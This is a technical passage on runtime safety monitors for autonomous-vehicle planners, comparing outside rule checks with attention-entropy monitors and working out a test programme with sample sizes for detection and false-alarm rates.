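In 2016, Koopman and Wagner proposed dividing a self-driving system into an actuator, which does the driving, and a monitor, which checks whether its behaviour is acceptable. The monitor can be much simpler than the planner, so engineers can test it more thoroughly. A dangerous plan gets through only if both components fail. If the planner makes a dangerous mistake in one of 1,000 situations and the monitor misses one in ten of those mistakes, one situation in 10,000 ends with an undetected mistake.

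This figure assumes that the monitor is equally likely to miss every kind of mistake. That assumption is doubtful for attention entropy because it comes from the planner's own calculations. Suppose that in 100 planning failures, attention scatters in 70 and stays on the wrong object in 30. A monitor that misses 10% of the first group and 80% of the second misses 7 + 24 = 31 failures. Engineers who tested it only on failures with scattered attention would expect it to miss 10.

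Aniculaesei and Elhajji's traffic-light monitor is an example of an outside check. When a light turns amber, it compares the car's distance from the stop line with the distance needed to stop and the distance the car can cover before the light turns red. It checks the driving system's decision against written traffic rules, regardless of how a neural network reached that decision. In simulation, the car broke no traffic-light rules at 30, 50 or 70 km/h. But the monitor covers only traffic lights, and an outside monitor can also make perception errors. Within 25 metres of the junction, this one had trouble telling the relevant light from its neighbours.

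*REDOUBT*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, addresses confident mistakes by measuring both how familiar the scene is and how certain the planner is of its path. It accepts a plan only if the scene is familiar and the planner is certain, so a confident plan in an unfamiliar scene counts as unsafe. A confident mistake in a familiar scene would still pass. The familiarity measure also depends on the planner, because it uses the planner's encoding of the scene. As printed, its formula adds a term that rises with the planner's confidence, which would make an unfamiliar scene look more familiar when the planner is confident.

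Researchers can measure how closely a monitor's failures follow the planner's. In the nuScenes tests by Xiong and colleagues, 11% to 21% of collisions involved a road user that the planner had not detected. RiskMonitor-T still ranked most of these as riskier than normal driving, perhaps because the planning token contained some trace of the missing object. But when the threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of safe frames, it detected a smaller share of these collisions than of the others on all four planners.

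The argument for an internal monitor is that some faults, like those of the damaged DAVE-2 networks, are hard to detect from outside until the vehicle starts to drive badly. Newer evidence comes from the head-on scenes in NeuroNCAP. The overlap rule, which uses the planner's explicit forecasts, barely reduced collisions there, while RiskMonitor-T, which uses the planner's internal tokens, cut them by about half. The tokens evidently contained information about collision risk that the forecasts lacked.

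A manufacturer can use both kinds of monitor, and NVIDIA's design includes at least the outside one. *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* states that NVIDIA pairs its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks, and NVIDIA's safety report recommends adding uncertainty estimates and guardrails to generative AI systems. In such a vehicle, attention entropy deserves credit only for detecting failures that the outside check misses. Suppose the outside check detects 80 of 100 failures and attention entropy detects 50, including 45 that the outside check also detects. Adding the entropy monitor then yields five more detections, along with all of its false alarms.

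### A test programme

The first step is to write down what counts as a failure and how early the alarm must come, before anyone looks at the monitor's results. A failure could be a planned path that would bring the vehicle within a metre of another road user, even if emergency braking later prevents contact. The required warning time depends on the response. To stop before a fixed obstacle, a vehicle needs a warning of at least

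t = r + v / (2a)

where r is the reaction time, v the speed and a the deceleration. The result is the time in which the vehicle would reach the obstacle at its present speed. At 50 km/h with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, t is 2.4 seconds for gentle braking at 3 m/s² and 1.0 second for hard braking at 8 m/s². An alarm that comes later counts as a miss, even if it precedes the collision.

Engineers should test the monitor on failures that were not used to design it or set its threshold. These should include unfamiliar surroundings, undetected road users, detected road users whose movements the planner misjudges, and faults in the planner itself. Confident mistakes should be a separate group because an entropy alarm is most likely to miss them. Researchers will leave them out if they find test cases by searching for moments when the planner seemed uncertain.

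Third, the monitor needs closed-loop tests with its response active, because recorded road users cannot react to a braking car. Running every simulated scene with and without the monitor allows a direct comparison. The scenes should include many ordinary drives as well as dangerous ones, with vehicles following behind, so that the tests can reveal any harm from needless responses.

The simulator itself needs checking. Topan and colleagues recommend rerunning a real drive in simulation with the same software and vehicle, and treating any difference in the outcome as a measure of the simulator's error. For this monitor, engineers should also compare the attention entropy in the two runs, because artificial images might shift the planner's attention without changing its path. A threshold chosen in simulation would then be wrong on the road.

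If the simulated results are good, the monitor can run on real vehicles, recording its alarms without affecting the driving. This measures the false-alarm rate in real traffic at little risk. Deciding which alarms are false takes human judgement, because a plan may have been unsound even if nothing went wrong, as the Motional robotaxi's stops for a cyclist showed. To find failures the monitor missed, reviewers also need to examine hard braking, driver takeovers and a random sample of periods without an alarm.

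Running the monitor silently cannot test the vehicle's response to an alarm, and some of the results will no longer apply once an alarm can trigger braking. Manufacturers would have to introduce the response gradually and keep monitoring it afterwards, which the UN rules require for the vehicle as a whole.

The team has to repeat the tests every time it retrains the planner, since changing the reward alone can shift attention enough to invalidate a threshold. Engineers can replay old recordings through the new planner to count false alarms, as long as they did not also use those recordings to choose the new threshold. Old failures are less reusable because the new planner may handle them correctly and fail somewhere else, so the team has to search for failures again.

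Developers should test the monitor's speed on the vehicle's own computer, with all its other software running. The slowest result matters more than the average, because an alarm that comes too late can be as useless as no alarm. Aniculaesei and Elhajji's monitor reacted in 40 to 65 milliseconds in simulation, within their limit of 100. For attention entropy, the measurement must include the time needed to extract or rebuild the attention weights. The software also needs a rule for missing values, because if the planner stops responding and produces no new weights, a monitor that keeps using the last entropy value could report normal operation.

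Speed comes last in this order, but a quick early measurement could keep a team from working for months on a monitor that is too slow. The team still has to measure speed again on the finished software.

### How many failures and how many hours

Suppose an engineer wants to show that the monitor detects more than 99% of failures. If the true rate were exactly 99%, the probability of detecting n independent failures without a miss would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this has to be no more than 5%:

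0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

A test of 299 failures without a miss is therefore enough. For false alarms, suppose the true rate were one per 100 hours. If they occur independently, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−T/100), and

e^(−T/100) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ 100 · ln 20 = 299.6 hours

About 300 hours without a false alarm support a rate below one per 100 hours. A larger test can tolerate some errors.

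| Errors in the test | Failures needed to support detection above 99% | Hours needed to support under one false alarm per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 300 |
| 1 | 473 | 475 |
| 2 | 628 | 630 |
| 3 | 773 | 776 |

The team has to choose the row in advance. If it extends the test after each error until the result looks good, the 95% confidence no longer holds. It also has to use the same threshold in both tests. Otherwise it could pass the first with a monitor that always sounds the alarm and the second with one that never does.

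A monitor only slightly better than the target will usually fail a test that allows no errors. A monitor with a true detection rate of 99.5% has a 22% chance of detecting all 299 failures. A monitor that averages one false alarm every 200 hours has the same chance of running for 300 hours without a false alarm.

Independent failures are hard to collect, and a large failure count may contain few of them. In the ThirdEye study, about 230 failures came from 20 laps with damaged networks, and the tool's frame-change score detected essentially all of them. If the failures were independent, this result would support a detection rate above 98.7%. If each lap counts as one observation, it supports only a rate above 86%. Repeated runs of one simulated junction have the same problem, as do 300 hours on a single bus route.

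A pooled result can also hide poor detection of one kind of failure. If only 15 of the 299 failures are confident mistakes and the monitor detects all 15, the test supports a detection rate above about 82% for confident mistakes. To support a claim of 99%, the monitor would have to detect all of 299 confident mistakes.

Waiting for failures on the road would take too long. If a planner produces one dangerous plan every 100 hours, collecting 299 would take about 30,000 hours, and longer if the planner is better. Most of the dangerous plans would have to come from simulation or a deliberate search, while the 300 hours needed to test for false alarms can come from ordinary driving.

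Neither test proves the main claim, that the vehicle is safer with the monitor. A direct comparison on the road needs even more data. In the example at the start of this section, the monitor reduces collisions from 10 to 6.8 per 1,000 hours. To have an 80% chance of detecting this reduction with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need roughly 10,000 hours of driving with the monitor and another 10,000 without it. If collisions were 1,000 times rarer, it would need about 10 million hours of each. Paired simulations need fewer runs because they compare the same scene with and without the monitor.

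A monitor can be useful without detecting 99% of failures. In the same example, it improved safety while missing 40% of them. Developers could claim a detection rate of only 50% in the safety case, and if the true rate is 60%, testing on about 150 independent failures would usually be enough to support that claim. The planner and the outside checks would then have to provide the remaining protection.

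### What the attention-entropy studies have tested

Of the published experiments, only the mobile-robot alarm and the study of planners trained on Waymo data are similar enough to attention-entropy monitoring to compare with this programme. The other entropy results concern attribution maps or candidate paths.

| Step | Waymo planners | Mobile robot |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of failure and warning time | No; the study measured risk in the scene | Partly; it defined leaving the route but set no required warning time |
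| Held-out failures of several kinds | No | Partly; new runs and buildings, but one kind of failure |
| Closed-loop tests with the response active | No; the planners drove in closed loop without an alarm | Examples only |
| Silent running on real vehicles | No | No |
| Repetition after retraining | No; it compared three planners but had no alarm to retest | No; the team reselected heads for new routes without retraining the model |
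| Speed on the vehicle's computer | No | Yes, on the robot's computer |

The robot study recorded enough failures to give a useful estimate of the detection rate, which was 42% in unfamiliar buildings, far below 99%. If a car's monitor raised a false alarm on 9.6% of half-hour drives, matching the robot's rate, it would raise one about every five hours, roughly 20 times the target rate of one per 100 hours.

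The Waymo study is too small to establish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, even if the team added an alarm that worked perfectly. The complete planner had eight failures, and detecting all eight would show only that the detection rate is above 69%. The 50 scenarios contain about six minutes of driving, so having no false alarms would show only that the false-alarm rate is below 29 an hour. Even the 50 minutes of recorded driving that Xiong and colleagues used for their collision monitor, with no false alarms, would show only that the rate is below 3.6 an hour.
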